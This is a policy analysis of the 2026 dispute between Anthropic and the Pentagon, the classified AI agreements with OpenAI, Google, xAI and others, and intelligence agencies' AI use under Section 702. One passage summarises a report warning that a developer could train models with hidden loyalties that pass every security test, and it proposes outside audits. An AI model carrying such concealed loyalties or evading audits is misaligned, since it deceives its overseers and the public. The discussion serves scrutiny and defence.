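Anthropic's main objection to fully autonomous weapons is that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. Amodei accepts partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and writes that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defense. Any manufacturer may set safety limits on how its product is used, and a developer has seen far more of its model's failures than a customer has.

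The Pentagon has its own testers and is responsible for the lives at stake. If reliability were the only problem, the two sides could have agreed on a test and dropped the prohibition on autonomous weapons once Claude passed it. Amodei's offer of joint research could have been a step toward such an agreement, so the Pentagon's lack of interest is hard to understand. But Amodei also wrote that autonomous weapons lack the judgment of professional troops and need guardrails that do not yet exist. A high accuracy score would not resolve that objection, which leaves Anthropic to decide when the guardrails are good enough.

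The argument about Claude's quality is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but the greater danger is a model that does exactly what its user wants. On this point, Anthropic was making a political judgment that the law permits too much. A company is entitled to turn down work on that basis, but it cannot claim special expertise in civil liberties as it can in the failures of its own model.

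### Limits built into models

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, gives a different reason for wanting some limits that officials cannot remove. It points out that anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed the help of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and clerks who can refuse to process the arrests. If AI systems do this work, a small group could take power without persuading anyone else. The report therefore calls for developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, so that a model refuses to help even when the order comes from the top.

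Refusing to help with a coup is in principle compatible with an "any lawful use" clause, because a coup is not lawful. But it can be hard to decide what is lawful at the time, because people who seize power usually claim legal authority, citing a declared emergency or a disputed election result. A model has only the orders and files it is given, and plotters can split the work into routine tasks such as drawing up a duty roster or a list of addresses. A model that refuses enough of these tasks to stop a coup might also refuse to help the government respond to a real insurrection.

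A government could also avoid the limits by using a more obedient model from another supplier. The paper recommends buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single system controls everything. This protects against anything a supplier has hidden in its model, but it also gives a plotter more models to choose from.

The most serious weakness is that a developer able to train a model to refuse certain uses could also train it to be loyal to someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that the head of an AI company could train models to serve that person secretly, and that such models might pass every security test. The Pentagon has a version of this fear about Anthropic, and an honest motive now does not rule it out later. Davidson and his colleagues propose that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. Limits of this kind are therefore worth having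 only if they are public and someone other than the developer can check them.

Anthropic's two prohibitions would have done little against a coup, because they were contract terms and a general who was breaking the constitution would be unlikely to obey them. Claude's training might have done more, but Anthropic had already made the government version less likely to refuse.

### The case for Congress

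Others want Congress to set the limits. Before the dispute began, Ashley Deeks proposed a law restricting high-risk uses of AI in national security. Both sides' arguments support such a statute, which would meet Blanche's demand that elected officials decide and address Amodei's complaint that existing law is out of date. It would also bind every supplier, whereas Anthropic's refusal mostly moved the work to its competitors. The Pentagon would not have to change its contracts, because a new prohibition would narrow what "any lawful use" allows.

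In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. The Pentagon can argue that Anthropic was trying to impose by contract a rule that Congress had declined to enact. Anthropic can answer that Congress did not require any company to sell the government tools for using such records.

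## The 2026 agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and others for classified networks

The Pentagon began arranging replacements for Claude before the deadline it had set for Anthropic passed. By 23 February 2026, xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, a defense official confirmed to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. Almost nothing else about the deal is public. xAI did not respond to Axios, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the text.

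Officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether Grok could do so alone. The Pentagon therefore sped up its talks with Google and OpenAI, and administration officials insisted that both companies had to accept the same standard. One source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal". OpenAI signed four days later, on 27 February, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed" and later said, according to the San Antonio Observer, that the negotiations had appeared "opportunistic and sloppy".

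### OpenAI's three limits

OpenAI published an account of the agreement on 28 February, with excerpts from the contract, and added two clauses on 2 March. The account named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. Anthropic had insisted on only the first two. OpenAI states the red lines without exceptions, but the contract language is more qualified and begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes".

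On surveillance, the first version mostly required compliance with existing law. Intelligence work involving private information had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches; the National Security Act of 1947, the basic statute for the intelligence agencies; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which governs spying inside the United States; Executive Order 12333 on intelligence collection; and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The contract ruled out domestic police work except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it. That act already limits the use of soldiers to enforce the law at home.

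This version added only one prohibition of its own, on "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Both phrases are weak, because monitoring under some constraint would be allowed and the Pentagon could argue that records anyone can buy are not private. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made the same objection as Amodei about purchased data, telling Fortune (2026) that having AI analyze it could amount to mass surveillance.

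The clauses of 2 March address that objection by stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and that the Pentagon understands this to cover commercially acquired personal information. Fortune (2026) gives phone location records and fitness app data as examples, and cites a report that Anthropic had sought similar guarantees. OpenAI's contract is stricter than the law here, since buying such data is legal.

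The new wording also drops the word "mass". Read literally, it would stop the Pentagon from using ChatGPT to watch even one American it suspected of spying. The Pentagon probably doesn't read it that way, because the same sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws". That phrase could mean that the ban agrees with the law, or that the ban applies only where the law already forbids the surveillance. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap, because an agency that picks up an American's messages while targeting a foreigner does not regard this as deliberate surveillance of the American.

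OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, named the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. OpenAI said that serving them would take "a new agreement", while Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A modification is much easier to make unnoticed. The exclusion applies to agencies rather than to all intelligence work, so the intelligence staff of a combatant command could presumably still use the model.

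The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not apply where no rule requires human control of a weapon, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for realistic testing before deployment.

OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, while its agreement covers only the cloud. The argument is good when applied to a drone that must keep working after the enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, or for one whose simple onboard software follows a target list that a model in a data center has drawn up.

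The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same kind of condition. OpenAI's models may not take over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". If no law or policy requires a human to approve the withdrawal of a security clearance, for example, this clause would not prevent a model from making that decision.

### What happens if the law changes, and who enforces the limits

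OpenAI says its contract's limits would survive a later change in the surveillance and weapons laws because the contract refers to those laws "as they exist today". The published text best supports this for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date, 25 January 2023. Other phrases, such as "applicable law" and "Department policy", have no date, and a Pentagon lawyer could easily take them to mean the rules in force on the day of use. Trump or a successor could amend Executive Order 12333 without asking Congress. A general clause elsewhere in the contract may fix the date, but OpenAI has published only excerpts.

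For enforcement, OpenAI points to its control of the "safety stack", the classifiers and other filters around the model, over which it claims "full discretion". If so, OpenAI could block a lawful request from the military, which is very close to the veto that Hegseth had told Anthropic no vendor would ever hold. Either the Pentagon let OpenAI have, through software, a power it had refused Anthropic in writing, or OpenAI's discretion is narrower than the phrase suggests. The second is more likely, because OpenAI itself says that the Pentagon had recently proposed a clause on "minimal refusal rates", so refusals clearly mattered to Pentagon officials.

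OpenAI could also terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke it, but it would first have to find out about the breach. Withdrawing its model in the middle of an operation would also give the Pentagon a much stronger case for designating OpenAI a supply-chain risk than it had against Anthropic.

The amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, differs somewhat from OpenAI's public account of the people involved. OpenAI promised cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Under the released clause, company engineers provide customer support, helping government employees install and use the system. They may work unusually close to the fighting, in "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands and theater components. An engineer at a command's headquarters may well notice misuse, but the passages that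 The Intercept describes do not give the engineer a duty to look for it or the authority to stop it.

Any such duty is probably in the section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The heading could mean that OpenAI's researchers check how the military uses the model, or that the Pentagon checks OpenAI. OpenAI could presumably tell the public which without revealing anything useful to an enemy. The amendment predates the clauses of 2 March, so no document released so far confirms the strongest surveillance wording.

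### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The harshest reading came from people close to the negotiations, who told The Verge, in an article that TechYes reproduces, that the Pentagon "didn't budge" and that OpenAI had agreed to follow laws that have permitted mass surveillance before. One of them said every line of the terms amounted to letting the military use the technology for anything technically legal. This reading fits the 28 February text better than the revised text, which limits the use of purchased data.

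Other critics could not judge the terms without seeing more of the contract. One told NBC News that a provision OpenAI had described did not really exist. Brian McGrail, senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called the revision "a step in the right direction" but wanted to see the whole contract before saying anything with confidence. McGrail's position is the most sensible one, because a definition or an order of precedence elsewhere in the contract can change the meaning of the published terms.

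Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected on different grounds, telling The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare, including about guardrails, that are "ultimately state obligations". The Pentagon made the same point against Anthropic. Khlaaf's objection applies to OpenAI even if its red lines hold, because the company then decides what its filters block in a war.

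OpenAI has replied that its signed agreement contains all three restrictions, and that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. In its first account, OpenAI also claimed that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. The two are hard to compare, because Anthropic's contract had firmer prohibitions but no technical means of enforcing them, whereas OpenAI says it runs filters. The filters should help keep the model out of drones. They can do less about surveillance, because a classifier, like a trained refusal, responds to the request without any information about the legal authority behind it.

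OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI laboratory and told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

### Google's agreement

Google signed its agreement two months later, on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement, and Google said it had amended its existing contract to give the Pentagon API access to its models.

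The public knows the terms of Google's agreement from a leak. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays an account by The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. According to that account, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that the Pentagon "should not" use it that way. The agreement gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

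This wording is weaker than OpenAI's. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses an expectation, while "shall not" creates an obligation. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause would not discourage mass surveillance of Americans if someone supervised it. Google's spokesperson used similar wording in a statement to Reuters. The clause is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly includes "target selection", which a model can do from a data center.

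OpenAI claims full discretion over its filters, whereas Google has reportedly promised to adjust its own on request. Google described its arrangement as access to commercial models on industry-standard terms, including on Google's own infrastructure. Google may therefore be technically able to keep its filters on but contractually required to loosen them.

Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, according to Fortune (2026). Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military. Current and former employees told Fortune that workers had lost the influence that made Google give up Project Maven in 2018.

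### The announcement of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". SpaceX was included because it had absorbed xAI. Later that day, the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, posted on X that Oracle had joined, and the official release, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists eight companies. Many reports count only the original seven, including Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

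The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing the details, so some of the agreements were not yet contracts when the Pentagon announced them. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying.

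The Pentagon calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", which stretches the term because several are not primarily suppliers of frontier models. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make leading proprietary models. Michael describes Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Oracle is best known for databases and cloud services. NVIDIA mainly makes the chips that the others use.

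Very little is public about the terms. OpenAI has published excerpts, one clause of Google's agreement has leaked, and officials have confirmed the standard that xAI accepted. Oracle (2026) announced that its deal is "for lawful use". For the other four companies, only the press release's phrase "lawful operational use" is public. Outsiders cannot tell whether that phrase, from May, means the same as "all lawful purposes" in February, or whether the May agreements replaced the earlier deals with OpenAI, xAI and Google or just announced them again.

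In a letter of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full texts of the agreements and an explanation of any differences between companies. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms were still those of 28 February, and whether the Pentagon had given any of the eight companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. The last question is a good one because the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's clause on purchased data two days before it notified Anthropic of the designations.

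### Reflection

Reflection, a young company backed by NVIDIA, is the most unusual supplier on the list. Warren pointed out in July that it had yet to release any AI model publicly. The other suppliers had publicly available products. Warren asked what criteria the Pentagon had used to choose Reflection, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives. Her letter contains no evidence that any official had.

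The agreement has a plausible ordinary explanation. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon wanted "open source" suppliers as well as proprietary ones, and called this a new effort for the department. With an open model, the Pentagon can hold the weights itself, run them on any network and retrain them without asking the developer. The supplier also cannot cut off its access. An early agreement with an American startup that plans to make such models would be reasonable if it commits little money. But the Pentagon has not disclosed the amount or its selection criteria, and outsiders cannot judge a company by its product if it has no public model.

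An open model would also lack most of what OpenAI describes as protection. Its developer could not run a safety stack on the Pentagon's copy and, like Meta with Llama, could limit the model's use only through a license.

### The move off Claude

Replacing Claude was slow because the Pentagon had built it into other software. Staff have to remove each integration separately, and any replacement must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system, according to Scientific American. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Each model also makes its own characteristic mistakes, so an analyst who knows where Claude tends to go wrong has to learn where Grok does.

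In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin transitioning away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Some units moved faster. Colonel Arlon Smith told Janes on 20 March that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

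The deadline for military components and contractors to remove all Anthropic software is 29 September, according to MeriTalk. Michael said the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of the transition by June and was deploying OpenAI's models and Gemini on classified networks with little disruption. Vincent reported that on 10 September Michael put the figure at about 90 percent and said all the work in Maven had moved "months ago". He did not explain what the percentages measured, which could be systems, users or volume of work, and the last tenth may have been the hardest.

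The lawsuits did not stop the move. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a California judge blocked one of the designations in August but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor, and that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in a separate case in September.

The migration appears to have finished by 5 October, a little over seven months after Trump's order. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), published in Prensa Libre, carries in Spanish the BBC's report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the BBC's story, adds that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was in so many systems. The BBC's report concerns the Pentagon's own use, and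 it is less clear how thoroughly the Pentagon's many contractors have removed Claude from the networks they run.

Michael says the change has "been great" and that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find Grok "way faster than both". He led the negotiations that failed, so he has a strong motive to praise the change. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. If the Pentagon stopped installing new versions of Claude after March, its users were comparing the latest ChatGPT with a Claude that was months old, at a time when models were improving quickly. The Pentagon has not published test results showing whether the new models make fewer mistakes.

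### Do several suppliers reduce dependence, or bargain away limits?

The Pentagon has reasons for using several suppliers beyond its quarrel with Anthropic. Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. The lead in AI changes every month or so, and a military with one supplier is stuck with a weaker model whenever that supplier falls behind. In the May announcement, the Pentagon promised a system that prevents "vendor lock", in which a customer cannot afford to leave a supplier.

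The seven-month migration is strong evidence that the Pentagon was locked in to Claude, but this was partly its own doing. Google's air-gapped system was authorized for secret data in May 2025, yet Claude was still the only frontier model on the military's classified systems in February 2026. The Pentagon could have ended its dependence without making any company accept new terms.

Having more suppliers also does not make it easier to switch between them. The Pentagon needs software that lets a command replace one model with another without months of work, and it has published little about whether the replacement for Claude in Maven was built that way. The suppliers also depend on each other, so a fault at a cloud provider could take down several models at once.

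Warren suspects that the new deals had another purpose. Her letter quotes a New York Times report that defense officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use", and it argues that the Pentagon was using other suppliers to apply pressure. This is compatible with Michael's account, because a buyer with several suppliers depends less on any one of them and can more easily refuse its conditions. Taxpayers ordinarily benefit when competition lets the government refuse a high price, but if it refuses a limit on surveillance, the people who lose that protection have no part in the negotiations.

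The agreements give this suspicion some support. The Pentagon had xAI's consent to "all lawful use" before it gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and it demanded the same from the others. OpenAI won its best clause in early March, when the Pentagon had just cut itself off from Claude and badly needed a substitute. By the time Google signed in late April, the Pentagon had two other suppliers, and Google's contract reportedly uses the words "should not" and requires the company to adjust its filters. But Google may have asked for less, and OpenAI's clause followed a public outcry as well as a shortage of alternatives. Three companies and fragments of their contracts are too little evidence to separate these causes.

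Having several suppliers weakens the limits on use even if no company concedes anything in negotiations. Once ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on the same classified networks, an officer whose request one model refuses can try another. The strictest company can keep its own product out of a task, but the task then goes to whichever supplier has the loosest terms. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every laboratory, which would have helped if it had produced a common minimum. Evidently it did not, since Google's leaked clause differs from OpenAI's.

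## Adoption by the intelligence agencies

Unlike the Pentagon, which announces many of its large AI contracts, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) rarely announce theirs. The public has to rely on officials' speeches, suppliers' announcements and anonymous sources. These agencies also hold large stores of private messages, including many that Americans wrote or received.

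The suppliers' statements, such as Microsoft's about GPT-4 and Anthropic's about Claude in Amazon's marketplace, show only that the models were available. Neither company named the agencies that became customers.

### What each agency has disclosed

The CIA built its own chatbot, Osiris, for public and commercially available material. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 intelligence agencies were using it for summaries and follow-up questions, according to the Associated Press. The CIA officials it interviewed would not name the commercial models behind Osiris.

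The CIA's later official statements are about its organization and the pace of adoption. In mid-2026 its director, John Ratcliffe, announced a new structure for the offices that buy and run technology, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). The former digital innovation office became a Directorate of Mission Systems, and offensive cyber work became a core mission. The CIA also plans to use a $1 billion Amazon program that helps intelligence agencies move to the cloud. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," Ratcliffe said, quoted in DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026). These statements don't show which frontier models CIA officers use or how many officers use them.

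The NSA, which intercepts communications and protects government networks, has been a little more specific. General Timothy Haugh, then its director, said in July 2024 that more than 7,000 of its analysts were using generative AI tools. In September 2026 its cybersecurity chief said AI could speed up work that takes analysts days or weeks (DiMolfetta, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*, 2026). In these official statements, Haugh did not specify the tasks and the cybersecurity chief gave no figures.

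In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary program for testing models, but the deputy director did not say which companies take part. The agency has both defensive and offensive interests in such tests, since a model that is good at finding software flaws threatens the networks the NSA defends and can help it attack others.

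The reports of attacks come from anonymous sources. In June, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the NSA was using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, in offensive operations, and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (Ferreira, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, 2026). In August, the Russian site SecurityLab carried a claim that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks (Antipov, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, 2026). The first report is more credible because other reporting confirms that the NSA had access to Mythos. The second is at most a lead to investigate. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations, so offensive use would not necessarily have broken the company's rules.

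The clearest official statement about AI use at the NGA, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, came in June 2025. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said the agency had begun circulating some intelligence products made without human involvement. A year later, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, another NGA leader, advised applicants to bring AI skills. Much of the NGA's AI consists of specialized models that find objects such as vehicles in images, and neither statement shows that the agency uses ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. OpenAI says its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon does not cover the NGA or the NSA.

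ODNI coordinates the other agencies and writes common rules for them. In December 2024 it set a standard for how analysts cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. An analyst who repeats a chatbot's claim should therefore cite it so that a colleague can trace it. In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then ODNI's director, said that AI had sped up the review of files on President Kennedy's assassination before their release.

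In October 2026 Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, also took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). He is responsible for the intelligence agencies' AI rules and now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. That may help the agencies get models faster, but it gives a major government customer a large say in how the government treats the companies that supply it.

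### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

In a memorandum of October 2024 known as NSM-25, President Biden told the agencies to adopt AI. The accompanying rules, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), divided the riskiest uses of AI in national security systems into prohibited and high-impact ones.

Some of the prohibitions only repeated existing law, such as the one on using AI to "unlawfully suppress" free speech. Others added to the law or made it more precise. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. They could not circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output without a warning to readers. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision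 to use nuclear weapons.

The framework treated a use of AI as high-impact if the output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, safety or rights. It presumed that several activities were high-impact, including labeling someone a suspected terrorist when that could affect their liberty or job, releasing malware that spreads without human oversight, and writing finished intelligence with AI alone. Summarizing intercepted emails for an analyst was not on the list, so an agency could treat it as ordinary office help until the summary became a principal basis for acting against someone.

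High-impact uses required a written risk assessment, realistic testing, trained operators and regular monitoring. Agencies had 180 days to comply, so the requirements took effect only in April 2025, under President Trump. A chief AI officer who waived a requirement had to inform the agency's head and the national security adviser within three days. Agencies also had to publish a yearly count of their waivers and include the details in existing civil liberties reports, which go to Congress. Congress had no similar way to see the inventory of uses.

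Agencies could add their own prohibited and high-impact categories of AI use. They had to publish these additions but could put some in a classified annex, so an outsider could read the common rules without knowing all the additions. NSM-25 also had its own classified annex, which covered other sensitive matters.

### What the Trump administration changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the framework, but the framework is the most obvious example of such guidance.

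The new memorandum prohibits using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It requires that uses respect the Constitution and privacy law, and it holds agency heads accountable for this. It has no list of prohibited or high-impact uses, so its standard for surveillance is close to the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon demanded from suppliers. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties without telling agencies how to protect them.

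The administration's reason, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is that NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The first charge presumably refers to the framework's checks for discriminatory bias. The second is harder to support from the text, which contains no instruction to rely on one supplier. However, slow approvals may have favored whichever company obtained them first.

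A new governance policy with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, were due to supply the details within 90 days, by 3 September. No public version of the policy appears to have been released by early December. The Committee on National Security Systems, which a companion order re-established (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, 2026), is helping to write the policy. Its members include the chief information officers of the Pentagon and the intelligence community, whose organizations are among the main users of the systems. The policy is to resemble the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", so it may restore some risk checks. Until it is published, the public cannot tell whether the agencies still observe the old prohibitions.

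NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the agencies depend on, and to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Anthropic is the obvious target, but the first requirement is also hard to reconcile with the full discretion OpenAI claims over its filters.

### The intelligence community's own directive

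A separate directive for the intelligence agencies, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dates from three days before Trump's inauguration. His administration at first only edited it, citing orders against diversity programs. The directive requires every agency to appoint a chief AI officer, audit its AI and enter its models in a central registry. Staff must have a way to report misuse, anonymously when appropriate. Agencies should tell recipients when AI has substantially shaped the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy prevents it.

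The registry would resolve many of the questions about which models these agencies use, but it is for the intelligence community, not the public. The directive mostly does not apply to free public chatbots used on ordinary terms, or to tests of a product that an agency is considering buying.

ODNI's online list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes ICD 505, whose risk rules incorporate NSM-25 and the framework "at a minimum". Both documents have apparently been rescinded, so the directive remains in force while its most important standards refer to withdrawn documents.

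The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2023 requires the director of national intelligence to set AI policies for the intelligence agencies and keep them up to date. By April 2026, the statute, as summarized in the US Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, extended this duty, as far as possible, to publicly available models used in classified systems, apparently through the fiscal 2026 act. The director must have policies on matters such as audits and documentation, but can decide most of their content.

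### Anthropic's models after the designations

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the supply-chain risk designations of March 2026 and the order to remove Anthropic's products applied to it. It still appears to have used an Anthropic model for months afterward. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that some of the agency's staff had lost access to Mythos, which means they had it until then.

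A few days later, Anthropic restored access for selected organizations with the government's permission, according to Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The NSA may have been one of them. The White House was thus controlling who could use Mythos, a separate issue from whether the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic. Other agencies also wanted the model despite Trump's order, but their technology leaders complained anonymously that they had no clear direction on how to get it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026).

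The simplest legal basis for the NSA's use of Mythos is the six-month phase-out that Trump allowed, since all the reported use falls within that period. But a phase-out normally covers products already in place. If the NSA first obtained Mythos after March, while the rest of the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's older products, it would probably have needed an exception.

NSPM-11 allows waivers of its rule on ending contracts. They may last up to a year and may cover "operational imperatives", testing or the sharing of threat intelligence. Agency heads must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but need not tell Congress or the public. No waiver for the NSA is publicly known. The government could have good reason to classify the networks that the NSA attacks with Mythos, but it is less clear why the existence of any waiver should be secret, since the Pentagon announced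 the ban openly.

The CIA and ODNI are outside the Pentagon, so the order that applies to them is the president's order to every federal agency. The public record does not show whether either agency used Claude after February 2026.

### When a model searches messages that include Americans'

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. The agencies also get the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners. The program collects hundreds of millions of communications from 246,073 foreign targets, according to an essay published by CERL, a center for ethics and law. Each year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep and share about Americans, and searching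 the stored messages, as explained in the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

Suppose an NSA analyst is following a foreign arms broker whose emails the agency has lawfully collected, and a machinist in Ohio has written to the broker.

To query an intelligence database about an American, for example by entering a machinist's email address, an analyst needs reason to expect foreign intelligence from the search, and the agency must record the search term, according to the US Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense*. FBI staff would normally also need approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. An auditor can later review the recorded terms and ask why someone searched for the machinist.

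The analyst now searches for the broker's address, retrieves 3,000 emails and asks a model to summarize them. Because the broker is a foreigner, the search doesn't have to be recorded as a query about an American, but the summary still describes the machinist, who is American. A person reading the same emails would have learned the same things, and the rules on sharing information about Americans still apply. The model mainly makes the review faster, though an analyst with only a day to read might never have reached the machinist's emails.

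The rules become less clear if the analyst connects the model to the whole database and asks who in the United States might be supplying the broker. The analyst has typed no American's name, but the model may turn the question into dozens of searches, including one for the machinist's name. The FBI's procedures, as CERL quotes them, define a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" stored contents. The definition does not require a person to choose the terms, so the better reading is that the agency must record every American's name that the model searches for. But many systems search by meaning. They convert the question and the messages into lists of numbers and retrieve the closest matches, so the machinist's name need not appear in any search.

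In the last version, the analyst gives the software a standing instruction to read all new messages overnight and list likely suppliers. Nobody asks about any particular person. In the morning the machinist is at the top of the list, with the relevant emails attached. Automated analysis has replaced the human query, and the log of search terms may be empty even though the software has examined every American in the new messages.

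*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, proposes human observability as the main test of whether an automated step is valid. Under that test, the overnight reading would matter less than the morning list, which a person sees. The test is workable because computers have to process messages just to store and sort them, and treating all processing as a search would make any database impossible to run. Its weakness is that the model's unseen rankings determine whom the analyst looks at. If the model wrongly flags the machinist because of an ambiguous joke, the damage begins before anyone can observe it. The note also analyzes a recent change in Section 702 procedures that probably involves AI, so the surveillance court may already have considered part of this problem in secret.

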